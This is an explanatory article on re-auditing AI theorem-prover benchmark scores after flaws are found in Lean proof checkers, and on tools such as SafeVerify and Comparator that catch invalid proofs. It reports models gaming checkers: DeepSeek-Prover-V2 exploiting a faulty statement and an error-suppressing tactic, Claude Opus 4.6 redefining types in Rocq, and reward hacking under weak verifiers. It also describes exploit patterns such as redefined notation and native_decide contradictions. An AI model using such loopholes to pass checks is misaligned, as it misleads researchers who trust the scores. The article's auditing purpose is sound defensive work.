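# Re-auditing AI theorem-prover benchmark results after a proof checker flaw is found

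## What a benchmark score in formal theorem proving claims

Formal theorem proving means writing mathematical proofs in a language so exact that a computer can check every step. The software that checks them is called a proof assistant, and the main ones include Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq). Over the past several years, AI developers have trained language models to write proofs for these systems. They rank these AI provers on benchmarks, which are fixed lists of theorems already stated in the proof assistant's language. A prover's score is the number or share of those theorems that it proves.

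A program called a proof checker decides whether each proof counts, and no human referee reads the proofs. This makes scores easy to produce and hard to dispute, as long as the checker is correct. When someone finds a checker flaw, meaning that the checker accepts invalid proofs, every score it certified comes into question and a re-audit follows. Auditors identify which results the flawed checker passed, run the stored proofs through a repaired or different checker, recompute the scores and correct the published record. How much this can settle depends on what the score was originally claimed to show.

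### From written proof to kernel

A Lean proof starts as text, usually a list of tactics, which are commands such as "finish this by linear arithmetic". Lean's reference manual divides the processing of a file into stages. A parser turns the characters into a syntax tree, macro expansion replaces shorthand with basic syntax, and elaboration translates the result into Lean's core type theory, a far smaller language. In that theory, a theorem's statement is a type, and a proof is a term (an expression) of that type. Finally, the kernel, a small program, decides whether the proof is valid by checking that the term obeys the theory's rules. The front end is all the code that turns text into terms and reports errors and warnings along the way.

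Tactics can be long, complex and buggy, but Lean's kernel, which only checks proof terms, rejects any bad term they produce. No similar check catches errors in the kernel itself. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, an online book about the kernel, describes it as the minimum machinery needed to build and check expressions in Lean's logic. It is still software, though, and a soundness bug in it can let a false statement pass as proved.

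Isabelle also relies on a kernel, but it works differently. Theorems are a protected data type, and only the kernel's functions, which apply the rules of inference, can create them. Proof commands call those functions. By default, Isabelle keeps the finished theorem without a full record of its derivation, so rechecking a proof usually means rerunning the written proof.

### Sorry, axioms and toolchains

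A kernel's approval means that a theorem follows from the file's assumptions, which may be extensive. Both Lean and Isabelle have a placeholder, `sorry`, that stands for a missing proof and lets people work on the rest of a file first. Lean's front end fills the gap with a special axiom and prints a warning rather than an error.

An axiom is a statement taken as true without proof, and ordinary Lean mathematics uses three. `propext` makes two propositions equal when each implies the other. `Quot.sound` makes two related elements equal once elements are grouped by that relation. `Classical.choice` supplies an element of any nonempty type. An axiom check lists the axioms a theorem depends on and compares them with a permitted list. *SqueezeBench* (Manrique, Xia and Szeider, 2026) permits only these three, which rules out `sorry` and also `native_decide`, a tactic that trusts compiled code with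 a computation the kernel would otherwise do.

*Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* (2026) describes a run of Claude Opus 4.6 on 244 theorems with only the Rocq compiler as a tool. The model correctly proved 198 of them, or 81%. Another 20 files compiled without errors but were invalid, 14 because they used Rocq's counterpart of `sorry` and 6 because they redefined a type, which changed the theorem's meaning. Checking only for compiler errors would have given a score of 218, or 89%.

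A proof is also tied to its toolchain, the exact versions of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, for which it was written. Both change constantly, and a proof that works with one release may fail with the next because somebody has renamed a lemma or changed a tactic. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao et al., 2025) used Lean 4.9.0 and had to leave out the PutnamBench problems that would not run on it, which reduced the set from 658 to 649, but still reported its result as 49 out of 658. *MerLean-Prover* (2026) used Lean 4.28.0.

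### miniF2F and PutnamBench

Most scores in this field come from two benchmarks. One of them, miniF2F, appeared in 2021 and has 488 problems, drawn from high-school competitions up to the International Mathematical Olympiad and from a collection of school exercises. Half of the problems form a validation set, which many developers also use in training. The other 244 form the test set, and "a miniF2F score" nearly always means a score on the test set.

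PutnamBench is harder. Its problems come from the Putnam Competition, a North American undergraduate contest whose median score is typically zero. The original paper, *PutnamBench* (2024), covered 640 theorems, and the University of Texas at Austin's *PutnamBench* page now lists 672 problems in Lean, 640 in Isabelle and 412 in Coq. Roughly 60% of Putnam problems ask for an answer as well as a proof that it is right. For these, PutnamBench can either include the answer in the theorem or require the prover to find it too. The live leaderboard has a with-answer and a no-answer track, according to *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026).

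The top reported scores on both benchmarks are at or near the maximum. According to Manrique and colleagues, the best miniF2F score rose from 29.2% in 2021 to 99.6% in 2025, or all but one of the 244 problems. On PutnamBench in Lean, the methods tried at launch in July 2024 together solved one problem. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) reproduces the leaderboard from January 2026, on which Logical Intelligence's Aleph Prover ranks first with 668. According to *Numina Fuse* (Asher, Cao and colleagues, 2026), four systems had reported 672 out of 672 with answers by the end of September 2026, and a fifth, Midas Prover, had reported the same count without them.

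When scores are this close, one invalid proof can change the ranking. Each problem on the miniF2F test set is worth 0.4 percentage points, and where four systems share a perfect score, an invalid proof from one of them drops that system out of the tie.

### One problem, from statement to leaderboard

Problem B1 of the 1988 Putnam asks for a proof that every composite number has the form xy + xz + yz + 1, with x, y and z positive integers. Before any prover could attempt it, somebody had to write it in Lean. The PutnamBench team did this by hand, and the Lean version amounts to the following: for all integers a ≥ 2 and b ≥ 2 there are integers x, y, z > 0 such that

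ab = xy + xz + yz + 1.

At this step the benchmark's maintainers do the checking, with help from volunteers. Tsoukalas (2024) announced *PutnamBench* on the Lean community's chat and described cross-checks among the team, but said that they had not written proofs of the theorems. Trying to prove a statement is a good test of it, since errors often come to light only then. Readers found faulty statements within the hour. The example here is more or less sound. Ralph Furman remarked in Tsoukalas' thread that it is slightly easier than the original because it gives the solver the factorization ab, but models performed about the same when he tried them on a version closer to the English.

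The key step is to take x = a − 1, y = b − 1 and z = 1, since (a − 1)(b − 1) + (a − 1) + (b − 1) + 1 = ab. GPT-4o found a proof that named these three values, used a linear-arithmetic tactic to show that each is positive, and used an algebra tactic to prove the identity. In March 2025 Tsoukalas posted one attempt from each of four other models. All four attempts used the right substitution but failed, mostly because of Lean syntax.

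One attempt per problem is a harsh test, and developers usually allow many. The standard measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is accepted. If v(i, j) is 1 when the checker accepts attempt j on problem i and 0 when it does not, then over N problems

pass@k = (1/N) · Σᵢ max( v(i,1), …, v(i,k) ).

The choice of k changes the score a lot. Ren and colleagues report 61.9% on the miniF2F test set at k = 1, 82.4% at k = 32 and 88.9%, or 217 problems, at k = 8,192. The maximum in the formula also magnifies checker flaws. Suppose a prover cannot solve a problem, but each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of slipping an invalid proof past the checker, independently of the others. At k = 32 the problem ends up wrongly marked as solved about 0.3% of the time. At k = 8,192 it is about 56%. (The 1 in 10,000 is purely illustrative.)

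For recent systems, k means very little, because they call Lean as they work, read the errors and try again. A reply to Xue (2026) on the same chat pointed out that this leaves no well-defined number of attempts. In its account of the perfect run, Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) reports one launch per problem in each run, but an average of 2,538 Lean calls per solved problem and a maximum of 37,061.

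A program called the harness runs the proof assistant and records each proof as passed or failed. In most published results, the laboratory that built the prover also runs the harness and decides what "passed" means. *MerLean-Prover* counts a proof as passed only if the file builds cleanly, the theorem's statement is unchanged, and an axiom check finds nothing beyond the three standard axioms. A harness that skips any of these checks may accept proofs it should reject. A harness can also reject correct proofs. A few weeks after posting the March results, Tsoukalas reported a bug in the evaluation code that had marked some correct proofs as wrong. After the bug was fixed, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking each went from no solved problems to one.

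The University of Texas at Austin's leaderboard page accepts results that come with a paper or preprint describing the method, and it does not mention rerunning the proofs. Some entries do seem to be checked further. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2025) reports that the company sent the results of an earlier Aleph run, which solved 637 problems, to the PutnamBench authors for verification on December 15, 2025, and that the results appeared on the leaderboard a week later. The perfect run of August 2026 was submitted and appeared on the same day. The company does not describe what the verification involved, so it is hard to know how much weight to give it.

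Outsiders mostly cannot check the proofs. Tsoukalas planned to keep them out of the public repository so that future models would not train on them, a sensible precaution that makes auditing harder. For a typical entry, the maintainers have checked the statement, the laboratory has checked the proof, and possibly nobody else has looked at either.

Lean's own leaderboard, lean-eval, is a newer benchmark that collects the proofs themselves and verifies them automatically with Comparator. This tool compares a submission with a trusted copy of the theorem and checks its axioms before the kernel checks the proof. lean-eval's submission rules also tie each entry to an exact version of the source code, which the workflow archives, so the proofs can be checked again if someone later finds a flaw in the checker.

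### Valid proofs and faithful statements

A benchmark score can overstate what the prover did even if every proof behind it is valid, because a valid proof establishes only the formal statement, which may not match the problem on the exam paper. According to Lean's manual, Lean's checks are meaningful only if one believes that the formal statement corresponds to its intended meaning.

The miniF2F problem mathd_algebra_275 shows how a formal statement can fail to match the English problem. The English version says that the fourth root of 11, raised to the power 3x − 3, equals 1/5, and asks for the same root raised to the power 6x + 2. The Lean version wrote the fourth root as 11 to the power 1/4, but Lean read 1/4 as a division of natural numbers, which rounds down to 0. This made the base 1 and turned the hypothesis into 1 = 1/5. Anything follows from a false hypothesis, so a single tactic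 can finish the proof. Thomas Zhu pointed this out in *ProverBench*, a thread opened by Rute (2025), and added that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had exploited the error while a rival, Kimina-Prover, had not found it.

The checker worked correctly in that case, and a recheck with a flawless kernel would accept the same proof. The remedy is to correct the statement and ask for a new proof. When the statement is good but the proof is invalid, the statement stays and the repaired checker should reject the proof. A faulty statement distorts the results on one problem for every prover that attempts it, while a checker flaw can affect any problem on any benchmark that used the checker.

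Statement errors are common. Asher and colleagues cite a revision of miniF2F that found mismatches in more than half of its formal statements. Mismatches do not always make a problem trivial, and some make it harder or impossible. Logical Intelligence says that Aleph produced counterexamples to 15 PutnamBench statements and that the benchmark's team verified this. A false statement has no valid proof, so if a harness had marked any of those 15 as solved, that alone would have exposed a checker flaw.

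One file can also contain both kinds of fault. ProverBench, a benchmark that DeepSeek released with its prover, incorrectly declared some problems' assumptions as axioms. One problem concerned a linear function T with T(1, 0) = 3, but the axiom asserted this of every linear function on that domain, including the zero function. In Rute's thread, Eric Wieser derived a contradiction from this axiom, and Alex Meiburg said that about a third of the problems contained an axiom. The mistake is in the benchmark's statements, but an axiom check that permits only the three standard axioms would flag any proof that relied on the faulty one.

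Because of corrections, "miniF2F" no longer refers to a single list of problems. Google DeepMind's *MiniF2F* is one Lean 4 version, the company Harmonic made another, and the Kimina team made a third. Ren and colleagues used the Kimina version with a further fix, and *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) also adopted the Kimina version. Wieser argued in Tsoukalas' thread that maintainers should fix mistakes as they find them, even though this can invalidate old evaluations, and noted that moving to a new version of Lean or Mathlib can also invalidate them.

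## Kinds of checker flaw and the results each puts in doubt

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) sorts defects in Lean benchmarks by the repair each one needs, which separates faulty statements from loopholes in proof checking. For the loopholes, it recommends stricter harnesses and patched versions of Lean. It puts all checker flaws in one group, but a re-audit needs finer divisions, because a lost warning may affect only the labs whose harness relied on it, while a kernel bug affects everyone who used that kernel.

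### Exposed results and exploiting proofs

An exposed result is any result that a flawed checker certified, whether or not the proof used the flaw. An exploiting proof is one that the checker accepted only because of the flaw.

Far more results can be exposed to a flaw than exploit it, as DeepSeek's miniF2F results show. DeepSeek released 439 proofs, covering both halves of the benchmark, after its own harness had passed them on Lean 4.9.0. In that version, when the `apply?` tactic failed, it could suppress the error messages that should have followed, so all 439 results were exposed. In the Lean community's chat thread about Ren and colleagues' prover, users who reran the proofs found one that exploited the flaw.

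Usually far more results are exposed to a flaw than exploit it, because exposure and exploitation have different causes. Exposure depends on the checker's version and settings, which an auditor can often look up without reading any proofs. Exploitation depends on the proof, and most proofs never use the faulty code. If a prover has a score of s problems and x of those results are exposed, the number with valid proofs could be anywhere from s − x to s until somebody rechecks them. For a kernel bug, x often equals s, so the lower bound is zero, which is correct but doesn't help anyone reading a leaderboard.

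Auditors can sometimes narrow down which results a flaw could affect before rechecking anything. If the flaw requires something visible in the file, such as a particular tactic, a text search will find the files that contain it. A search for `apply?` found just one of the 439. But a search covers only the triggers people know about. Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, asked the Lean developers about the flaw, and Kim Morrison replied that releases from 4.13.0 onward printed the errors properly. A day later Zhu found a variant that still worked in the current release. A text search is therefore useful for deciding which files to recheck first, but the others should be rechecked too.

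### Lost warnings and harnesses that rely on them

Lean can signal a bad proof in several ways. The proof may produce an error, a warning about `sorry` or an unexpected axiom, or the theorem may be missing from Lean's environment, its store of accepted definitions and theorems. In many front-end flaws, one of these signals fails to appear.

Bugs that suppress Lean's `sorry` warning continue to appear. Wieser (2025), in *sorry warning not shown when Elab.async is disabled*, reported one in October 2025, months after the `apply?` fix. With part of Lean's parallel processing switched off, he put `sorry` in a helper lemma inside each of two theorems, and Lean printed only one warning. He guessed that Lean had reused the helper lemma from the earlier theorem. An axiom check should still catch such a proof.

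The axiom check has also had faults. In Lean 4.19.0, certain errors left a theorem visible to the front end but absent from the kernel's records. The axiom check skipped anything missing from those records, so it printed that the theorem depended on no axioms. Lean still printed the original error, so a harness that checked for errors would have rejected the proof. With the `apply?` flaw, the build looked clean, but a request for the theorem's axioms failed because Lean had never stored the theorem. A harness that checked both the build errors and the theorem's axioms would have caught both faults.

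A lost warning inflates a score only when the harness counts a proof as successful because no warning appeared. Huajian Xin, who had worked on DeepSeek's earlier prover, said in the thread on Ren and colleagues that the earlier prover's harness relied on warning messages and that the newer one should use the same mechanism. In Zhu's thread, Morrison said that any AI pipeline must itself confirm that the theorem it claims to have proved is in the environment.

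The tool lean4checker, which replays a compiled file through the kernel, also accepted the `apply?` example because the bad theorem was not in the file. In *A better Lean checker*, a thread started by Rute (2025), Mario Carneiro, who develops an independent checker for Lean, made the general point that confirming a compiled file is well formed is not enough, since the file could be empty.

Exposure to this class of flaw depends on how a laboratory checked its proofs as well as on its Lean version. If two laboratories both used Lean 4.9.0 but one looked up each theorem by name and listed its axioms, that laboratory's results are not exposed to the `apply?` flaw.

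Harnesses can also fail when Lean works as designed. The faulty axioms in ProverBench are one example, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend that harnesses forbid axioms in problem files and any files they import. Jason Rute recalled that his team's paper on an earlier prover, Graph2Tac, had a problem with an axiom of False that nobody had checked for. Every result obtained with such an axiom in scope is in doubt, and an axiom check identifies the proofs that used it.

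### Statements that change their meaning

Lean users can redefine notation, including the notation in the theorem they are supposed to prove. In May 2025, Rute gave a two-line example that makes the plus sign on natural numbers stand for multiplication, then proves that 1 + 0 = 0. The kernel is right to accept this, since the expression it receives means 1 × 0 = 0. The file also builds cleanly and passes both lean4checker and the axiom check, but Lean prints the theorem as 1 + 0 = 0.

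David Xu posted a similar example in which the square root of 2 equals 2, because the file had redefined the square root as a function that returns its input. SafeVerify, which compares each submission with a reference statement, rejected it because the submitted theorem, when fully expanded, did not match the reference. Of the ordinary checks, only this comparison catches redefined notation.

Exposure to this flaw depends on what the harness lets a prover write. If the harness supplies everything up to the start of the proof and the model fills in only the rest, the model cannot redefine anything beforehand. If the model submits a whole file, every result is exposed. Whole files also let provers set up their own lemmas and definitions before attempting the main theorem, a useful step that the stricter format prevents.

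Both Lean examples came from people testing the system, but models do this too. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, redefined types in Rocq.

### Computation trusted outside the kernel

The kernel is slow at long calculations, so some proofs use the tactic `native_decide` to run them as compiled code. Up to Lean 4.28, the kernel itself ran the compiled code, and the axiom check listed a general axiom for trusting the compiler. *Heads up* (Breitner, 2026) announced a different design, which arrived with Lean 4.29. The tactic now runs the calculation and, if the result is true, adds an axiom asserting that specific result. The axiom check lists each of these axioms separately.

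*ofReduceBool and all that* (Carneiro, 2025) argues that trusting the compiler is a much larger assumption than it sounds, because a library can attach replacement code to a definition. The compiled program runs the replacement while the logic still refers to the original, so the two must agree in every case. Carneiro described this as trusting an unbounded set of compiler extensions, and thought the old axiom was useful only for confirming its absence. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that faulty replacements and bugs in code generation have already produced proofs of False.

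A fault of this kind became public in September 2026, when the security company Trail of Bits published a mock proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* traces the fault to a low-level function that extracts part of a string. For a one-byte piece starting at an extremely large position, the function's logical definition gives the empty string, but the compiled version returned the entire original string. A proof could therefore establish by ordinary evaluation that the piece was empty and by native evaluation that it was not. Any theorem follows from that contradiction, and Lean's editor displayed the check marks for a finished proof.

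The company found the mismatch while using GPT-5.6 to test a new code-review method. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory-safety part about three hours after the report and fixed the rest within five days. All stable versions up to 4.33.1 are affected, and version 4.34.0-rc1 contains the fix.

Far fewer results are exposed than that range of versions suggests. The mock proof's axiom list contains the three standard axioms and a fourth that `native_decide` added. A harness that permits only the standard three, as *SqueezeBench* and *MerLean-Prover* do, would have rejected the proof, so scores from such a harness are not exposed. The scores in doubt come from harnesses that allowed native computation. For those, the newer design makes auditing easier because each axiom states the particular result it asserts.

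A harness can enforce the ban by checking for the tactic or for the axiom it uses. When Rothgang (2025), in *Linter for native_decide*, proposed an automatic warning against the tactic in Mathlib, Damiano Testa asked whether it should look for the axiom instead. Checking for the axiom is better for benchmarks, because other tactics, such as `bv_decide`, also use native computation. A list of forbidden axioms written before Lean 4.29 would not contain the newer names, but a list of permitted axioms works with either design.

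According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, external checking tools cannot handle proofs that used native computation in Lean versions before 4.29, because the tools have no access to Lean's compiler. In May 2025, Oleg Murk ran SafeVerify on a `native_decide` proof that 2 + 2 = 4, and the tool rejected it. Such a rejection means only that the tool cannot confirm the proof, so an auditor would be wrong to count the proof as an exploit.

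### Bugs in the kernel

The checks described so far all depend on the kernel being correct. If the kernel accepts a false proof, the build is still clean, the theorem is in the environment and its statement matches the reference. The axiom list may contain nothing unusual, and replaying the proof through the same kernel repeats the mistake. An auditor needs a repaired kernel or an independent checker without the same bug to find the fault.

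Lean's developers fixed two such bugs in July 2026. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes one, issue #14484, which did not affect proofs checked with Comparator, the recommended tool for untrusted proofs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) describes the other, and even Comparator could accept proofs that exploited it.

Kernel bugs put the most results in doubt. VulnCheck's security advisory *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* lists every version of Lean 4 before 4.32.2 as affected. If that is right, every benchmark result checked with those versions is in doubt unless an unaffected checker also accepted the proof. A strict harness does not protect against a kernel bug, and the proofs may contain no suspicious tactic or axiom to search for.

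### The dispute over the term "soundness bug"

Commenters argued on 1 May 2025 about whether a flaw belonged in the kernel category. Jason Rute, who works on AI provers, had written in the thread on Ren and colleagues' paper that DeepSeek's model had probably found and exploited a soundness bug in Lean. Patrick Massot, a mathematician, objected that "soundness bug" has a precise meaning and refers to the kernel. Rute meant a fault in the axiom check, which Massot said could be called a bug in a convenience command. Massot thought the main failure was that an AI pipeline never checked whether the kernel had accepted the proof.

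Rute withdrew the term but was still worried. He pointed out that a student could use the same trick to cheat on a Lean assignment, and guessed that 99% of Lean users never run an external check. If a model could get past Lean's command line and its axiom check with ordinary tactics, AI researchers could not rely on those tools alone.

Rute had also treated two separate faults as one. Thomas Zhu distinguished them, and Xu's tests showed that the axiom-check fault was absent from Lean 4.18.0. DeepSeek had used 4.9.0, so its model could not have exploited that fault. Rute apologized for being too sensationalist. Zhu had at first suggested that the problem was in DeepSeek's pipeline rather than in Lean, but he retracted much of that after more testing showed that Lean 4.9.0 itself was suppressing the errors.

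Massot was right that the `apply?` flaw should not be called a soundness bug. That label would have led auditors to recheck far too many results. If the kernel is unsound, every result it certified is in doubt, including Mathlib's own theorems, and replaying the proofs through that kernel cannot remove the doubt. If the fault is in the front end, the same kernel can still recheck the proofs, as long as somebody confirms that each theorem is present and correctly stated.

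A flaw that is not a soundness bug can still inflate benchmark scores. A score depends on the harness and the front end as well as the kernel, and an invalid proof adds a point wherever the fault lies. Six days after the argument, Rute proposed that Lean adopt an official tool for comparing proofs with reference statements and checking their axioms. He wrote that if the tool ever passed a bad proof, people should treat the failure like a kernel bug even if it technically was not one. This seems the right level of urgency for benchmarks, and it does not require redefining "soundness bug".

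### Why rare flaws matter when a prover searches

Many attempts magnify a rare flaw, as the pass@k example showed, and the size of the effect is easy to work out. Let e be the probability that a single attempt produces an invalid proof that the checker accepts. The chance that this does not happen is 1 − e, and if the attempts are independent, the chance that it never happens in k attempts is (1 − e)^k. The probability of at least one false acceptance is therefore

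1 − (1 − e)^k.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 reported solving 49 of 649 problems in its main PutnamBench result, with 1,024 attempts per problem. With e = 0.0001, the same invented figure as before, the formula gives each unsolved problem a chance of 1 − 0.9999^1024, or about 9.7%, of gaining a false solution. About 58 of the 600 unsolved problems would then have gained one, which is more than the number it reported solving.

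An error rate that high would probably attract attention. A rate of one in a million might not, since testing the checker on 10,000 invalid proofs would have only a 1% chance of revealing the flaw. Across 600 unsolved problems with 1,024 attempts each, the same rate would still produce an average of 0.6 false solutions, enough to matter near the top of a leaderboard.

Real attempts are not independent, because they come from the same model and some problems suit a given flaw better than others. Suppose e still averages 0.0001, but is 0.01 on 1% of the problems and 0 on the rest. Each problem in that 1% is then almost certain to have a false acceptance within 1,024 attempts, and the expected number of false solutions drops from 58 to 6. The formula can therefore overstate the damage, but repeating the whole experiment would very likely produce the same six false solutions and appear to confirm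 them.

*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes a method that searches a tree of possible proofs, using the harness's output, including its detection of `sorry`, as the reward. Searches like this generally explore higher-reward branches more, so if the harness wrongly rewards an invalid step, the search may spend more of its attempts near that step.

Reinforcement learning also changes the model, making it more likely to generate the kinds of proof the checker accepts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) says the verifier rewards every accepted response, "whether correct or hacked". Accepting an invalid proof can therefore raise e for later attempts, including attempts on other problems. If training raised e from 0.0001 to 0.001, the probability of a false acceptance within 1,024 attempts would rise from 9.7% to 64%.

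Ammanamanchi and colleagues predict that provers trained this way will find and exploit any loophole that increases reward. The evidence supports the weaker claim that a loophole can take over training but does not always do so. In one simulation in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, correctness rose briefly and then fell while the reward kept rising. In another, both rose throughout. The two simulations started with the same acceptance rate and the same share of hacked responses, and differed only in which responses the verifier rejected.

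*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) measured the effect during training, though on ordinary mathematics answers rather than Lean proofs. At each checkpoint, the researchers compared the reward with GPT-4o's judgment of the model's answers to 1,000 training questions. With one small language model as the verifier, the two diverged sharply after about 450 training iterations. The model in training had learned to earn the reward with a single character, such as an opening brace, or a long stretch of gibberish. A rule-based verifier showed no such instability. Lean's kernel is much more like the rule-based verifier, so the experiment shows how quickly a model can learn to exploit a weak checker but gives little evidence of how often Lean has such weaknesses.

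For Lean, the main example is `apply?`. People in the chat were puzzled that DeepSeek's model had used it so little, and Rute remarked that the model could have solved everything that way. Aniva's explanation was that the model had not been trained long enough to come to rely on it. In his own thread, Rute said that a model that discovered a cruder loophole, such as a debugging option that turns off the kernel's checks, would quickly stop producing real proofs, and its developers would never release it. If he is right, the exploits that reach published results are mostly the ones a model uses sparingly, which are also the hardest to notice.

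Finding a loophole before training takes less work than finding it afterward. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing the verifier before training, by feeding it large numbers of generated inputs and looking for wrong verdicts. The paper's examples are programming tasks and structured calls to software tools, but the same method could test a Lean harness, starting with the invalid proofs from past incidents.

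## How a stored proof is rechecked

Laboratories usually store benchmark proofs as text, so a recheck starts by compiling them again. Auditors can then add stronger checks to rule out faults that can remain even when a proof compiles without errors. The number of checks needed depends partly on the proof's source. The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the reader. It counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious.

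### Compiling the file and finding the theorem

The weakest check is to compile the file and look for errors and warnings. A clean build normally means the kernel accepted a proof of the theorem, which rules out most unfinished proofs and most mistakes by tactics. But the result is only as trustworthy as the notation and definitions in the file and everything it imports. The build can also be clean even if a lemma the theorem depends on contains a `sorry`.

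Compiling a Lean file is risky because the file can run arbitrary programs while Lean processes it. In Rute's thread on a better checker, Niels Voss pointed out that a file could alter the Lean installation so that Lean always accepts certain proofs, which would make later checks on that computer unreliable. An auditor who rebuilds hundreds of submissions should isolate each build from the others.

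Next, the auditor looks up the theorem by name in the compiled result. This takes almost no work, because requesting the theorem's axioms normally fails if the theorem is absent, as it did in the `apply?` case.

The axiom check searches the proof term for axioms, then every definition and theorem the term uses, and so on until nothing is left. Mario Carneiro said that this code was correct as far as he understood, provided that the kernel could have built the environment being searched. Code in a submitted file can tamper with that environment, so the axiom check is more reliable after the kernel has rechecked every declaration.

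### Replaying the proof with lean4checker

When Lean compiles a file, it saves the definitions, theorems and proof terms in a binary `.olean` file. The tool lean4checker reads that file and sends each declaration through the kernel again, without rerunning any tactics.

Voss, who posted a history of these tools in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025), thought that lean4checker grew out of a September 2023 discussion. Jannis Limperg had used Lean's metaprogramming features, which let a file change how Lean behaves, to "prove" a false statement without the axiom check detecting a problem. Securing those features seemed impractical, so Sebastian Ullrich suggested a separate program to recheck the compiled file. lean4checker also catches accidental bugs, such as errors in how Lean tracks proofs that it processes in parallel.

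The `--fresh` option makes lean4checker replay the file and everything it imports. Without it, users can save time by replaying only certain files and treating a library such as Mathlib as already checked.

A pass means that the kernel accepted every declaration that lean4checker replayed. The tool doesn't check which theorems the file contains, what they state or which axioms they use. It also assumes that the compiled file has a valid structure and that Lean's kernel is correct.

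### Comparing the theorem with a reference statement

*SafeVerify* adds most of the missing checks. According to Voss's history, its developer, who goes by GasStationManager, may have written it after people exploited an earlier website for coding problems with proofs. SafeVerify takes a compiled target file, which contains the reference statements, usually with `sorry` in place of each proof, and a compiled submission file, which should contain the same theorems with real proofs.

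SafeVerify first replays the target and submission files through the kernel, using code from lean4checker. For each declaration in the target, it looks for one in the submission with the same name, kind and type. The kind matters because a prover could otherwise declare the result as an axiom instead of proving it. Finally, SafeVerify checks that the submission uses only the three standard axioms.

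Suppose a benchmark asks for a proof that n(n + 1) is even for every natural number n. A submission first redefines the plus sign on natural numbers so that every sum equals 0, a variation on Rute's redefined addition. It then copies the benchmark's theorem word for word. The theorem now means only that n × 0 is even, which takes one step to prove.

Like Rute's file, this one passes a clean build, the axiom check and lean4checker, and the printed theorem looks right.

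The difference lies in the term that Lean builds from the statement. A plus sign is general notation, and during elaboration Lean fills in which addition operation it stands for. Written out, the two statements are roughly:

- Reference: n × add[standard](n, 1) is even.
- Submission: n × add[redefined](n, 1) is even.

SafeVerify finds the theorem in both files, confirms that each is a theorem, and compares their types. One type contains the standard operation and the other contains the submission's own, so SafeVerify reports a "theorem type mismatch" and rejects the submission.

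A prover could also change a definition that the benchmark supplies. SafeVerify guards against this by comparing the bodies of definitions as well as their types. It makes an exception when the target's definition depends on `sorry`, because the solver may be meant to fill it in. If a finished definition calls an unfinished one, this exception lets the submission change the bodies of both, which the benchmark's author may not intend.

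SafeVerify has two other gaps that matter for a re-audit. It doesn't replay imported files, and Carneiro noted that a submission could import a second file by the same person that SafeVerify wouldn't check. GasStationManager replied that this was safe for the original use, where each submission was a single file added to a fixed Lean installation. SafeVerify also starts from compiled files, so users have to provide their own protection during compilation.

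Rob Lewis's autograder solves a similar problem for university courses. It compares a student's homework with the instructor's version and awards points for complete proofs, as *Lean 4 Gradescope Autograder* describes. Instructors can also choose which axioms to allow for each exercise. The autograder now checks its verdicts with Comparator, because its own processing of a student's file might not be trustworthy.

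These tools differ in how closely two statements have to match. A syntactic comparison requires identical expressions, while a comparison up to definitional equality also accepts expressions that Lean can show to be the same by unfolding definitions and calculating. This looser test still produces some false rejections. In *Does anyone use Comparator?* (Rute, 2025), Thomas Zhu said that ByteDance's Seed-Prover team compared final proofs with the original statements up to definitional equality. A few failed because a standard header placed before the theorem had changed the statement, but the team inspected those cases by hand and found no hacks. Auditors should also inspect mismatches by hand before calling them exploits.

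### Comparator, step by step

Henrik Böving developed Comparator at the Lean FRO, the organization that maintains Lean. The AIMO team, which runs a series of AI mathematics competitions, gave feedback. In *FRO's new verifier* (Rute, 2025), he described the principle as assuming that the reference file is fine and that the submission may be "arbitrarily evil". The documentation for Lean's *Comparator* gives six steps.

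1. Comparator compiles the reference file, called the challenge, inside a sandbox program named landrun. The sandboxed process can read the computer's files but can write only to the project's build directory and the system's device directory. This step relies on the challenge and everything it imports being trustworthy. If they are, the sandbox is only an extra precaution.

2. A separate program called lean4export converts the compiled challenge into text, again in a sandbox. Comparator generally avoids loading compiled files directly, because Lean reads them straight into memory and they could be a point of attack. The result depends on lean4export working correctly.

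3. Comparator compiles and exports the submission in the same way. This step runs untrusted code, so it relies on the sandbox having no bug that would let the code escape. The auditor must also run Comparator without administrator privileges. Someone who already has a safely built copy of the submission can skip the compilation.

4. Comparator checks that every declaration used in the theorem's statement is the same in both files, including basic definitions to which the kernel gives special meaning. Böving said that this comparison is syntactic. Its value depends on the challenge stating the right problem.

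5. Comparator searches the proof for axioms and rejects any that are missing from a permitted list. Here the auditor is relying on the list. Böving warned that `native_decide` remains as exploitable as ever if the list allows its axioms.

6. Comparator replays the submission through Lean's kernel. Auditors can also turn on nanoda, an independent checker, in which case both have to accept the proof. With Lean's kernel alone, the result depends on that kernel being correct. With both, it depends on at least one of them being correct.

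Also, nobody should have compiled the submission in the same place before the check, because compiling it could have altered the challenge. Boris Alexeev, who uses AI to work on open problems, objected in Rute's thread on Comparator's use that he compiles his proofs many times while writing them. Rute suggested keeping the challenge somewhere safe, such as an online repository, and running the final check on a fresh machine. A re-audit can do the same, as long as it takes the reference statements from the benchmark rather than the laboratory's copy.

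Comparator can't fully check solutions to the roughly 60% of Putnam problems that ask for an answer when the prover has to supply that answer. A challenge can leave a definition blank for the answer, but Comparator's documentation shows how a solver could cheat. If the task is to say whether the Riemann hypothesis is true or false, a submission could give "the Riemann hypothesis" as its answer and prove that this answer is equivalent to the hypothesis. The proof would be valid but wouldn't show whether the hypothesis is true. The documentation therefore requires an additional check of every such answer, possibly by a person. A perfect score on the no-answer track would require reviewing about 400 answers.

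### Which check detects which flaw

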